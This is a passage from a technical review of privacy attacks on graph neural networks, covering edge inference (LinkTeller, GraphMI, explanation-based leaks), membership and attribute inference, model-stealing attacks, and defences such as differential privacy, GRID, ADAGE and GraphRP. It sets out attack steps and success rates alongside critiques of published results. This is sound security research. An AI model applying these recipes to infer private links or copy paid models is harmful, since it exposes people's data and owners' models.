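| A property of the whole graph | The model learns it from many nodes | Graph-level DP, for a model trained on many graphs | Edge-level and node-level DP |

### Linked nodes get similar answers

Averaging over neighbours tends to make linked nodes more alike. In the earlier example with five accounts, D and E start with the values 0 and 8 and have 4.67 and 4 after one layer. He, Jia and colleagues used this effect in 2021 for the first link-stealing attacks on GNNs. The attacker asks for the class probabilities of two nodes and guesses that they are linked if the two lists are similar. *GRID* (Lou, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.94 for linked papers and 0.63 for unlinked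 ones on Cora, a graph of research papers and the citations between them. A value of 1 means the lists have the same proportions.

Similar answers don't prove that an edge exists. Accounts A and E both have the value 4 after one layer, although no edge joins them. Studies therefore usually report the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random linked pair above a random unlinked pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. When Lou and colleagues repeated the 2021 attacks, an attacker who saw only the probabilities reached an AUC of 0.93 on Cora and 0.63 on ENZYMES, a chemical dataset. An attacker who also knew node attributes and part of the graph reached 0.96 on Cora and 0.89 on ENZYMES.

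Some of this success doesn't depend on the model. Papers that cite each other tend to use the same words, so an attacker who knows the words can guess citations without sending a query. Olatunji and Funke (2022), in *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations*, measured an AUC of 0.80 for this method on Cora. No privacy budget can prevent it, because it doesn't use the model's responses. On a graph of Bitcoin traders with only eight features each, the same method reached 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

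An attack with a high AUC can still produce an unreliable list of edges. The usual tests contain as many linked pairs as unlinked ones, whereas a payments graph with 10,000 accounts and 50,000 edges has about 1,000 unlinked pairs for every edge. Suppose an attack finds 90% of the edges and wrongly flags 10% of the unlinked pairs. It would flag 45,000 real edges and about 5 million false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged pairs would be real. The attack is more dangerous when the attacker already has a short list of suspected links.

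### Changing one node to find its neighbours

*LinkTeller* introduced an attack that can produce reliable lists of edges. The attacker is a customer who has the nodes' features, while the server has the edges. The attacker sends the features of a set of nodes, and the server adds the edges and returns each node's score for every class. To find a node's neighbours, the attacker increases that node's features slightly, sends the whole set again and records how much every other node's scores change. After doing this for each node, the attacker labels the pairs with the largest changes as edges. A set of 500 nodes takes about 500 altered queries.

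Suppose the attacker raises A's feature from 2 to 2.2 in the five-account example. After one layer, B's value rises from 3 to 3.10 and C's from 2.67 to 2.73. D and E don't change, so A's neighbours must be B and C. With two layers, the change also reaches D through C, but D's value rises by only 0.022, compared with 0.083 for B and 0.044 for C.

The main tests used samples of 500 nodes that the model had not seen in training, and the attacker knew roughly how many edges joined them. On a graph of friendships between Twitch users in Russia, 71.8% of the pairs the attack flagged as connected were real edges (its precision), and it found 78.5% of all edges (its recall). On a graph of interacting proteins, precision was 89.5% and recall 91.9%. The older method of comparing answers had an AUC of 0.64 on the protein graph but a precision of 0.3%. Flagging fewer pairs can raise the attack's precision.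 When the attacker flagged a quarter as many pairs on the Russian graph, 95.1% were real edges. The attack worked less well on graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, and its precision on the protein graph fell to 12.7%.

A service that accepts only account numbers blocks this attack because the customer can't change any features, but a fraudster might still open new accounts. In Lou and colleagues' Link-Infiltrator attack, the attacker opens two accounts and links one to each of two targets. If adding the second account changes the service's answer for the first, the targets are probably linked. The attack reached an AUC of 0.91 on Cora. Lou and colleagues point out that ordinary activity around a target can cause the same kind of change, so a busy network would produce false alarms.

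### From ε to an attack's success

*LinkTeller* proves that when EdgeRand or LapGraph protects a graph, an attacker who knows only the density of edges among the targeted nodes can achieve a precision of at most e^ε times that density. With a density of 0.1% and ε = 1, the limit is 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. The table compares this with the limit for a group of well-connected accounts whose density is 1%.

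| ε | Highest precision at 0.1% density | Highest precision at 1% density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 14.8% | No limit |
| 7 | No limit | No limit |

*LinkTeller* reports the attack's measured success as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. At 0.1% density and ε = 1, the theorem limits F1 to about 0.005 even if the attack finds every edge. Measured F1 was almost 0 at the smallest budgets, as the theorem predicts for sparse graphs. At large budgets, the attack did nearly as well as without a defence. The researchers warn that the protection is unreliable above ε = 5.

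Nodes with many edges got less protection than nodes with few. The researchers attribute this to the noise, which disturbs a short list of neighbours more than a long one. The difference is also consistent with the theorem, because a group of well-connected nodes usually has a higher density.

Nearly every privacy budget that stopped the attack greatly reduced the GNN's accuracy, and the GNN was often only slightly more accurate than a network that ignored the edges. On the Russian Twitch graph, however, the private GNN at ε = 7 was more accurate than the network without edges, and the attack found relatively few edges, especially for nodes with few friends. But at that budget the theorem limits precision only for densities below 0.09%, so this success depends largely on the attack the researchers used. On the protein graph, the network without edges was more accurate than the GNN, so an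 owner would have no reason to use the edges.

In a balanced test, ε-DP limits the attacker's AUC to e^ε / (1 + e^ε), provided the attacker can't already tell linked pairs from unlinked ones. At ε = 1, the limit is 0.73. This limit is a worst case, like the corresponding one for membership inference, and some designs leak much less.

The noisy sums in GAP are an example. Suppose an attacker knows everything except whether one particular edge exists, and considers both possibilities equally likely. The edge moves the sum by a distance of 1, and at ε = 1 the noise on each number has a standard deviation of 5.35. The best possible attack checks which of the two possible sums is closer to the published one. It is right with probability

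Φ(1 / (2 × 5.35)) ≈ 53.7%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By post-processing, the answers can't reveal more about the edge. If the firm publishes fresh sums every night for a year, the distance in the formula grows to √365, or about 19, and the attacker is right 96% of the time.

### Explanations can reveal more than predictions

Some services explain each prediction with a score for how much each feature mattered. Olatunji and Funke found that these scores can expose the server's edges, even if the customer supplied the features, because linked nodes often get similar explanations. Their simplest attack only compares the explanations of two nodes. The table gives its AUC on Cora for six explanation methods. Fidelity here means how often the model's prediction stays the same when random values replace the features that the explanation leaves out.

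| Explanation method | Attack AUC | Fidelity of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Grad-Input | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Zorro-S | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Zorro | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GraphLIME | 0.51 | 0.19 |

The two gradient-based explanation methods, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each feature, leaked the most and were among the least faithful to the model, so an owner could drop them and lose little. GNNExplainer leaked almost nothing because it gave nearly every feature the same importance, which also makes its explanations uninformative. Zorro and Zorro-S give faithful explanations that leak a lot, so an owner has to weigh faithfulness against privacy. Explanations that name the important neighbours or edges would disclose parts of the graph directly, without any attack.

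Olatunji and Funke defended against the attack by applying randomised response to Zorro's explanations, which mark each feature as important or not. Cora has 1,433 features, so a privacy budget of 0.0001 per feature adds up to 0.14 per explanation. The attack's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.56, while fidelity fell only from 0.89 to 0.84.

The stated privacy budget doesn't fit the published results. At 0.0001 per feature, the mechanism keeps each mark with a probability of almost exactly 50%, so the explanations would be nearly random and the AUC should be close to 0.5. Yet the paper reports that 74.7% of the original marks survived. The reported entropy also corresponds to about 370 marked features per explanation, whereas random marks would give about 716. Both figures suggest that the experiment flipped about a quarter of the marks. If so, the budget was ln 3, or 1.1, per feature and nearly 1,600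 per explanation, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

The noise stopped this attack, but it damaged the explanations more than the fidelity score indicates. By the same entropy measure, an explanation marked about six features without noise and 370 with it. A customer who receives the noisy explanation learns little about why the model made its decision.

### Recovering edges from the trained model

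In the attacks described so far, the server uses private edges when it answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, tried to recover edges from the trained model itself. Their attacker has the model's weights and knows the nodes' features and labels. The attack, GraphMI, starts with an empty graph and adjusts the strength of every possible edge until the model predicts the known labels. It penalises graphs that connect dissimilar nodes or have too many edges. It then refines the result using the model's representation of each node and samples a graph from the estimated edge probabilities.

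GraphMI reached an AUC of 0.87 on Cora. A version for attackers who don't have the model's weights submits trial graphs to the service and receives only labels. It uses these labels to estimate how each change to a graph would affect the predictions, and it reached an AUC of 0.85 with 10,000 queries. GraphMI performed much better on some edges than others, with an AUC of nearly 1 for the 5% of edges that most influenced the model's predictions.

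Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with DP-SGD. The table gives the results on Cora.

| ε | Model accuracy | AUC with weights | AUC with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 65% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 78% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| No DP | 80% | 0.87 | 0.85 |

DP-SGD weakened the attack only when it also ruined the model's accuracy. At ε = 10, the model's accuracy and the attack's success were both nearly as high as without DP.

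These results don't prove that edge-level DP fails. Zhang and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as differing in "one record" without saying whether a record is an edge or a node. Ordinary DP-SGD assumes that a record affects only its own gradient, which isn't true of an edge in a GNN. The AUC of 0.60 at ε = 1 is below the limit of 0.73 that edge-level DP would set, but the experiment doesn't establish that this limit applied.

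It is also unclear how much of the attack's success depends on the model. An AUC of 0.60 is worse than the 0.80 that Olatunji and Funke obtained on Cora by comparing features, so an attacker who has the features would do better to compare them and ignore the private model. On Citeseer, another citation graph, comparing attributes beat GraphMI even when the model had no defence. Running the attack on a model trained without the private edges would show how much of its success comes from the features and labels alone.

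Zhang and colleagues had more success by changing the training graph. Adding false edges between nodes with similar features reduced GraphMI's AUC to 0.60 and left the model 64% accurate, compared with 48% for DP-SGD at the same AUC. This defence has no DP guarantee, but it suggests that changes designed for a graph can reduce accuracy less than general-purpose noise does.

### GRID: noise that fits the graph

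Lou and colleagues propose GRID, a defence that leaves training unchanged but alters the class probabilities in the model's answers so that two linked nodes look no more alike than nodes several (usually three) steps apart. If it made linked nodes as different as possible, an attacker who knew about the defence could look for unusually dissimilar pairs.

GRID selects a set of "core nodes" that includes at least one end of every edge whose ends look too similar, because changing the answers for both ends separately could make the two changes cancel. On Pubmed, a citation graph with 19,717 papers, it selected 3,201. For each core node, GRID searches for the change that best disguises its links without altering the predicted label. The owner limits the total change to a node's probabilities. With a limit of 0.4, a service with two classes could change probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and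 0.3.

The table gives the AUC at this limit for the attacker who knows node attributes and part of the graph. The adaptive attacker also knows how GRID works and trains the attack to treat nodes three steps apart as linked.

| Dataset | No defence | GRID | GRID, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Cora | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Pubmed | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AIDS (molecules) | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
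| ENZYMES | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

GRID left model accuracy unchanged, whereas GAP's accuracy fell to about 60% at ε = 1 in the same study. GRID also reduced the AUC of *LinkTeller*'s attack on Cora from 0.84 to 0.61, although the attack still found 75% of the edges.

The low AUCs probably understate the remaining risk. With GRID in place, the attacker on Cora scored 0.70 despite knowing the node attributes. This is again lower than the score from comparing features in Olatunji and Funke's tests. The two studies sampled Cora differently, but a gap this large suggests that the altered answers misled the attacker. A careful attacker would give those answers less weight. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may exist and leave a proof of protection to future work.

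GRID guarantees that the predicted labels don't change, and this promise is incompatible with edge-level DP. Suppose the model labels an account as fraud, but would label it as legitimate if one edge were missing. GRID returns "fraud" with probability 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. The DP inequality would require

1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ,

which is impossible for any ε when δ is below 1. GRID also calculates its noise from the true edges, so the noise itself might reveal something about them. Lou and colleagues describe its privacy as based on experiments. An owner who can't accept any wrong labels may still prefer it, but should not quote an ε for it. It also does nothing against attacks that use only labels, such as Zhang and colleagues' version of GraphMI for attackers without the weights.

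### Node membership

An attacker may want to know whether an account was in the training data. For example, if the firm trained only on accounts it had investigated, membership would reveal that the account had been investigated. Node-level DP limits the true positive rate that any such attack can achieve at a given false positive rate, by the inequalities given earlier.

Edge-level DP is not a substitute, because the account's features and label can still affect the weights. GRID doesn't address membership at all.

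A transductive service can also reveal membership without any attack on the model. If the firm returns a prediction for one account number and an error for another, the customer learns which account is in the stored graph. Adding noise to the weights or the predictions doesn't hide this. The firm would have to make its responses to unknown account numbers look like its responses to known ones.

### Node attributes

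Message passing mixes the features of neighbouring nodes, so the answer for one account can expose another's data. In the five-account example, A's value after one layer is 4, the average number of payments made by A, B and C. An attacker who knows that A and B made 2 and 4 payments can work out that C made 3 × 4 − 2 − 4 = 6. Real networks apply learned weights and several layers, which make the calculation harder but don't guarantee privacy.

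Edge-level noise protects attributes poorly because an account's features affect the sums of all its neighbours. Suppose an account contributes to 100 noisy sums, and an attacker who knows everything else must decide between two opposite feature vectors of length 1. The two possibilities differ by a distance of 2 in each sum, or 20 over all the sums together. With the edge-level noise for ε = 1, an attacker who can see the sums is right with probability

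Φ(20 / (2 × 5.35)) ≈ 97%.

The same noise held the attacker to 53.7% for a single edge. Limiting this leak takes node-level or local DP.

DP limits what a model learns from any one record, but it doesn't stop an attacker from applying a general pattern to a particular person. Zhang and colleagues trace model inversion to an attack on a medical model, in which the attacker combined the model with a patient's demographic data to predict the patient's genetic markers. Such an attack relies on a correlation between the markers and the model's output, so it can work equally well on patients who were never in the training data. Similarly, if the payments model learns that accounts with a certain pattern of transfers usually belong to gambling businesses, its answers may expose a new gambling business.

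### Graph-wide properties

A firm may also want to hide its total number of customers, the share of accounts it considers fraudulent or how densely its network is connected. Edge-level and node-level DP both allow a model to reveal such facts precisely. LapGraph deliberately measures the number of edges so that its noisy graph has the right density. If it uses 1% of a total budget of ε = 1 for the count, the Laplace noise has a scale of 100, and the result is within about 300 of the true number 95% of the time. For a graph with 50,000 edges, that is an error of at most 0.6%, while every edge keeps its privacy guarantee.

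A smaller privacy budget makes little difference here. To hide whether the firm's graph has 50,000 or 60,000 edges, the guarantee would have to cover a change of 10,000 edges at once, and the basic bound for that is 10,000 times the budget for one edge. A budget of 0.0001 per edge would bring the bound down to 1, but with that much noise the model could learn almost nothing from the edges. Graph-level DP could hide such differences, but it wouldn't be useful for a firm with only one graph.

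Zhang and colleagues compared the overall structure of the graphs that GraphMI reconstructed from models without DP with that of the originals. On Cora, the distribution of the number of edges per node had a cosine similarity of 93% with the original. For three other statistics, which describe how tightly neighbours cluster and how central each node is, the similarity was 99.9%. These scores overstate the attack's precision because the researchers sorted each statistic into only ten bins. In a sparse graph, most nodes fall into the same bin for some of these measures, so even a poor reconstruction can score highly. On Polblogs, a graph of links between political blogs, the similarity was 82% for the number of edges per node and 76% for closeness, a measure of how near a node is to all the others.

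## Copying graph neural networks when responses are noisy

A GNN's answer about an account depends on the account's neighbours, so an attacker who cannot see the edges does not know the full input. In the five-account example, an attacker who knows every feature but misses the edge between A and C would calculate a value of 3 for A after one layer instead of 4. A surrogate trained on that incomplete graph learns to associate the right answer with the wrong input, which also causes errors in its answers about other accounts.

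Attackers have copied GNNs well using guessed edges and very few queries. The noise researchers have added to GNN outputs has mostly hurt customers at least as much as it has hurt attackers.

### Guessing the missing edges

*Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) counts an attack as successful if the copy performs like the target, even if its weights and architecture differ. Its attackers may lack some of the node attributes or the edges. Without edges, an attacker infers a substitute graph from the attributes and trains the copy on it. According to *A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (2023), the study's seven attacks reached a fidelity of up to 90%. The first published attack on a GNN had reached about 80% on two citation graphs, with access to only part of each graph.

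*Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021) studied services that accept a customer's own graph. An attacker who has features but no edges first links nodes with similar features. The service may return class probabilities, embeddings or two-dimensional projections of the embeddings, which customers use for plotting. If it returns embeddings, the attacker trains an encoder (the part of the network that produces embeddings) to reproduce them, then adds a small classifier. On the citation graph Pubmed, copies made this way were 83.9% accurate when the attacker queried 3% of the nodes and 87.0% accurate when the attacker queried 27%.

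Later results suggest that an attacker who has the features gains little from the edges. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, the strongest attacks did almost as well with only the features or only the edges as with both. One attack trained an extra model to reconstruct the edges, which took between 90 and 976 minutes per run, while the simplest attacks took one to three minutes. Zhao and colleagues found the extra time hard to justify. Models were harder to copy on graphs in which linked nodes usually belong to different classes. On one such graph, built from words in a Wikipedia article, the best attacks that used real data reached only about 77% fidelity with a medium budget, while on most of the ten graphs the best attacks exceeded 90%.

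Some published figures may overstate the attacker's success. *Dagger* (2026) points out that the open-source code for many attacks sends the target the full graph and keeps only the answers for the chosen nodes. An attacker who had only a fragment of the graph would get different answers. *Dagger* uses labels alone, queries only fragments around the chosen nodes and limits the budget to 5% of the training graph.

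Attackers can also copy graph foundation models, which are large models trained on many graphs so that they can handle new ones without further training. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) found that an attacker without the original training data could build a high-fidelity copy by querying such a model with public graphs. The copy also worked well on new graphs.

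Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, adapt methods that recover a network's exact weights from the labels it returns. They had to deal with two problems that ordinary networks don't pose: the queried nodes influence each other's answers, and the attacker doesn't know how the model combines information from neighbouring nodes.

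### A copy from 100 labels

Most of these attacks assume a generous supply of queries. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, showed that an attacker with plenty of unlabelled data needs very few. Their attack has three steps:

1. The attacker builds an encoder without contacting the service. For an inductive target, a network with random weights is enough, because averaging over neighbours already groups similar nodes together. For a transductive target, the attacker trains the encoder on the unlabelled graph.
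2. The attacker sorts the resulting embeddings into as many clusters as there are queries and asks for the label of the node nearest the centre of each cluster.
3. The attacker trains a small classifier on those labels and puts it on top of the encoder.

The table compares this attack's fidelity with that of older attacks on the same budget. For the first five graphs, the comparison is with the 2021 attack, which also received embeddings. For the last three, it is with an adaptation of the 2020 attacks.

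| Graph | Queries | Target accuracy | Fidelity, older attack | Fidelity, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 100 | 94.8% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| CS (co-authors) | 100 | 93.9% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Physics (co-authors) | 100 | 96.0% | 91.6% | 92.7% |
| Photo (products) | 100 | 93.0% | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| WikiCS (articles) | 100 | 72.5% | 81.0% | 73.6% |
| Cora | 10 | 83.3% | 45.7% | 72.5% |
| Citeseer | 10 | 72.1% | 41.1% | 72.4% |
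| Pubmed | 10 | 80.0% | 67.5% | 80.1% |

Podhajski and colleagues write that their method consistently beats earlier ones, but on WikiCS its fidelity was 7 points lower. Much of the high fidelity on Physics follows from accuracy alone. The target was 96.0% accurate and the copy 91.2%, so they had to agree on at least 87.2% of nodes even if the copy had learned nothing about the target's mistakes.

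An output defence can do little against this attack. The attacker builds the encoder from their own data, so adding noise to embeddings cannot damage it. Only the 100 labels come from the service, and a limit of 100 queries would be too low for most paying customers.

### Flipping one label in ten

Podhajski and colleagues also ran the attack against a service that changes each predicted label with 10% probability. They do not claim a DP guarantee for this noise. If the service picked each wrong label uniformly at random from the other four classes of the Physics graph, one answer would satisfy DP with ε = ln(0.9/0.025), or about 3.6. For 100 answers, the basic composition bound would be 358, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection.

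| Graph | Copy's accuracy, exact labels | Copy's accuracy, 10% flipped | Fidelity, exact labels | Fidelity, 10% flipped | 90% of the original fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 82.5% | 79.1% | 82.7% | 71.2% | 74.4% |
| CS | 78.4% | 77.9% | 79.2% | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Physics | 91.2% | 90.0% | 92.7% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| Photo | 86.8% | 82.5% | 89.8% | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| WikiCS | 65.5% | 62.7% | 73.6% | 73.4% | 66.2% |

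On four of the graphs, fidelity fell by 8 to 12 points while accuracy fell by at most 4.3. Judging by the last column, this may be because the researchers compared the copy with the service's flipped labels, which would reduce even an unchanged copy's measured fidelity by about a tenth. The figures for CS and Physics match that reduction almost exactly. The copy's agreement with the model's answers before noise was added may have hardly changed.

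The published results do not include the accuracy customers would lose, but we can estimate it. A Physics model with 96.0% accuracy would give the right answer about 86.5% of the time after the flips. The stolen copy scored 90.0%, so it would have been more accurate than the service's answers to customers.

Flipped labels do more damage when the attacker has only ten labels, because each wrong label is then a tenth of the training data. The copy's accuracy fell by 8.4 points on Cora, 3.6 on Citeseer and 9.8 on Pubmed, though results on Cora varied by more than 8.4 points between runs.

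### Gaussian noise on scores

Researchers have more often added Gaussian noise to a GNN's numerical answers. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* added plain Gaussian noise to embeddings and projections, and *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) added it to predictions and projections. Both measured the copy's accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues tested noise with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.20 on the scores for each class. They do not claim a DP guarantee either, and the noise could not provide a useful one. Raw scores have no fixed range, so one record might change them by any amount. Even if the scores were probabilities, which can differ by a distance of at most √2, the formula for GAP's noisy sums would give ε ≈ 59 for a single answer with noise of 0.20 and δ = 0.00001.

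The next table gives results for the simplest attack at a quarter of the largest budget. The comparison is with a service that returned only exact labels. The last column gives the share of a fixed set of check nodes whose labels did not change under the stronger noise.

| Graph | Fidelity: exact labels / σ = 0.05 / σ = 0.20 | Service accuracy: exact labels / σ = 0.05 / σ = 0.20 | Labels unchanged at σ = 0.20 |
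|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 91.6 / 90.3 / 86.2% | 68.8 / 67.6 / 66.3% | 91.0% |
| PubMed | 94.9 / 94.9 / 92.9% | 78.2 / 77.9 / 75.9% | 94.7% |
| CoauthorCS | 99.0 / 98.8 / 97.8% | 88.1 / 87.8 / 88.2% | 98.8% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 77.8 / 77.3 / 71.9% | 39.5 / 37.7 / 37.8% | 81.2% |
| RomanEmpire | 77.7 / 76.8 / 71.8% | 42.7 / 42.7 / 40.6% | 82.2% |
| AmazonRatings | 94.0 / 91.9 / 78.3% | 41.6 / 42.0 / 41.2% | 80.0% |

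The weaker noise lowered the attacker's scores by at most about 2 points on these six graphs. On AmazonRatings, the stronger noise lowered fidelity by almost 16 points, to 78.3%, and accuracy by less than one point. The fall in fidelity may overstate how well the noise prevented copying, because the benchmark defines fidelity in this test as agreement with the defended model. If the defended model's answers include the noise, even a perfect copy of the model without noise would match only about 80% of them, so 78.3% is close to the highest possible score.

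The accuracy figures also understate what customers lose. The AmazonRatings model is wrong more often than it is right, so randomly changing a label can correct it. About one customer in five still received a label that differed from the model's own. On the graph of computer products, the stronger noise lowered fidelity from 82.5% to 62.6%, but the results varied by 25 points between runs and only 55% of the labels were unchanged.

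*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) tested much stronger noise on ACM, a graph of research papers in three classes. The table gives the accuracy of the copy and of the service for one of the target models, a graph attention network.

| Noise | Copy's accuracy | Customers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| σ = 0.05 | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| σ = 5 | 36.3% | 37.0% |

Customers and the attacker lost almost the same amount at both noise levels. Xu and colleagues describe this as noise on embeddings and claim no DP guarantee, but the figures match their results for probabilities. If the noise was on probabilities, σ = 5 would give ε ≈ 1.4 for one answer and about 29 for the 226 answers the attacker collected. An ε of 29 is too large for a meaningful guarantee over the whole attack, even though this noise made the service's answers little better than guesses.

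### Differentially private GNNs as targets

No one seems to have published an experiment testing an extraction attack against a GNN trained with differential privacy, whether by GAP, ProGAP, PrivGNN or a version of DP-SGD. Zhao and colleagues call DP training a natural next addition to their benchmark. For now, claims about how well these models resist copying rest on analogy with image classifiers, where experiments gave conflicting results.

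After training with DP-SGD, the server runs an ordinary GNN with noise in its weights. The noise is the same for every query, so an attacker should be able to learn its effects along with the rest of the function. ProGAP was 97.8% accurate on Reddit with an edge-level budget of ε = 1. A stolen copy with 95% accuracy would have to agree with it on at least 92.8% of nodes.

GAP might be harder to copy for accounts with few edges. At ε = 1, the noise in the stored sum for such an account is larger than the sum, and the thief cannot calculate that noise from the features and edges. Where the noise determines the label, the copy will get unqueried accounts wrong, but the label is also of little use to a paying customer.

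### Does PrivGNN resist extraction?

The PrivGNN paper's claim of robustness to model stealing holds only for the private graph. The privacy guarantee still holds if the owner publishes the student model's weights, so it does not prevent anyone from copying the student.

If the owner keeps the student behind a paid service instead, a thief can query it like any other GNN. This is easier because the student learned from a public graph, so the thief can use the same nodes and edges instead of guessing them. The student also answers without fresh noise, so the thief never has to repeat a query.

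### ADAGE: more noise for more varied queries

Xu and colleagues designed ADAGE, a defence that is not differentially private, to hinder thieves more than it harms customers. They assume that an ordinary customer asks about one part of the graph, while a thief has to explore all of it.

Before opening the service, the owner divides the training graph into communities, groups of nodes with many edges among themselves, and calculates the average embedding of each. When a query arrives, the server finds the community with the nearest average and adds it to the list of those the customer has already reached. If the share reached so far is τ, the server swaps the score of the predicted class with that of a randomly chosen class with probability

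ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(10·(1 − 2τ))).

| Share of communities reached | Probability of a swap |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25% |
| 33% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 88% |
| 80% | 99.8% |

For embeddings, ADAGE adds Gaussian noise that grows even more steeply as the customer reaches more communities. With the settings for ACM, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.001 when the customer has reached 20% of the communities and 1 at 40%.

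On the ACM dataset, the defence reduced the accuracy of a copy of the graph attention network from 88.5% to 36.9%. For customers who stayed within one part of the graph, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 88.7%. With three other kinds of GNN, customers lost between 0.4 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy. Customers who asked about five parts of the graph got answers that were 86.8% accurate.

The result for the attacker is hard to reconcile with the formula. The attack used 226 queries, and the owner had defined 300 communities. Even if every query reached a new community, the defence would have swapped only about 76 of the 226 answers for a random class, because the probability of a swap starts very low. A third of those swaps would have changed nothing, because the random class can match the predicted one. More than three quarters of the labels would therefore be unchanged, and a copy trained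 on them should do far better than guessing among three classes. One explanation is that the experiment calculated the final coverage first and applied that level of noise to every answer, which a service that answers queries as they arrive cannot do.

The attack with 100 labels should therefore get past ADAGE. On the Physics graph, where Xu and colleagues also use 300 communities, 100 well-spread queries reach at most a third of the communities. The expected number of swapped answers is below one. Xu and colleagues did not test this attack, although two of them helped develop it.

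They did test three attackers who know about the defence:

- Repeating each query up to 200 times barely helped. With 2,000 repetitions, the copy made from embeddings was still about 14 points less accurate than without the defence. The owner could prevent averaging altogether by fixing the noise for each node.
- An attacker who knew the communities and kept most queries within one of them reached 55.2% accuracy from embeddings, compared with 87.3% without the defence.
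- An attacker with several accounts could divide the communities among them. For embeddings, ADAGE transforms the numbers differently for each account, and the attacker has to learn how to align them. With 20 accounts the copy reached 70.7%, but the alignment took more than 1,000 times as much computing as training a new model.

The third defence cannot be used for labels, since "fraud" has to mean the same thing to every customer. Three accounts that each cover a third of the communities would together receive almost exact labels for the whole graph. Xu and colleagues suggest checking customers' identities and making informative queries more expensive.

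The assumption about ordinary customers also fits the payments firm badly, because a large bank has customers all over the network. If the bank's queries reach half the communities, ADAGE swaps half the answers, and with two classes a quarter of all its answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that customers with varied queries face stronger penalties, but they expect such customers to be rare.

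### Detecting suspicious queries

A service can also look for signs of extraction and act only when it finds them. ATOM, for example, looks for extraction from GNN services by examining the sequence of a customer's queries. Answers stay exact until such a detector raises an alarm, so detection alone provides no DP guarantee and does not protect against an attacker who needs only a few queries.

Zhao and colleagues' tests of older detectors show how uneven this kind of defence can be, though they did not test ATOM. PRADA checks whether a customer's queries depart from an expected distribution. On CiteSeer it reduced the simplest attack's fidelity from 91.6% to 33.5% without reducing the service's accuracy. On Cora, with the same default settings, it cut the service's accuracy from 79.6% to 40.2%. Adaptive misinformation, which gives misleading answers to queries that look unusual, harmed the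 service more consistently. On PubMed it lowered fidelity by 33 points and the service's accuracy by 34.

### GraphRP: distorting answers about unfamiliar graphs

*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) proposes GraphRP, a defence that evaluates each query separately. GraphRP protects models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules, but does not yet work for services that classify single nodes.

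The server summarises the structure of each submitted graph by its number of edges per node, its clustering and a few numbers called eigenvalues, which describe its overall shape. It then measures the squared distance d from this summary to the nearest of five typical summaries from the training data. A gate turns the distance into a number between 0 and 1:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−10·(d − t))),

where t is a learned threshold. In every layer, the model adds α times a fixed distortion to the value of each node. The owner trains the distortion to leave answers about familiar graphs alone and to push answers about unfamiliar ones away from the model's original prediction.

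The distortion contains no random noise, so GraphRP provides no DP guarantee for its answers. For the same reason, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query.

The table compares GraphRP with random changes to the answers, again without a DP guarantee. The surrogate is a GraphSAGE network trained on probabilities.

| Data | Defence | Copy's accuracy | Customers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | None | 76.5% | 94.5% |
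| | Random changes | 73.4% | 92.5% |
| | GraphRP | 60.3% | 93.2% |
| ENZYMES (proteins) | None | 56.1% | 66.3% |
| | Random changes | 52.7% | 64.5% |
| | GraphRP | 36.4% | 64.7% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | None | 63.5% | 84.5% |
| | Random changes | 60.3% | 81.2% |
| | GraphRP | 52.1% | 81.6% |

GraphRP reduced the copy's accuracy much more than random changes did, while reducing accuracy for customers slightly less. Wen and colleagues put the loss of accuracy for customers at under 2%, but it was 3 points on NCI1. The defence also slowed answers by about 8%. A stronger surrogate still reached 68.2% accuracy on NCI1, down from 82.0%. The paper does not report fidelity, so it is unclear how often the copies matched the service's answers to ordinary customers.

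GraphRP's success depends on attackers sending unfamiliar graphs. The attacker's graphs were unfamiliar in the main tests because it had no data like the owner's. When a tenth of its queries came from the private data, the copy's accuracy on MUTAG rose from 60.3% to 63.6%. *Model Stealing Attack against Graph Classification with Authenticity, Uncertainty and Diversity* (2023) reports that detectors could not tell its synthetic graphs from genuine ones, but GraphRP has not been tested against that attack.

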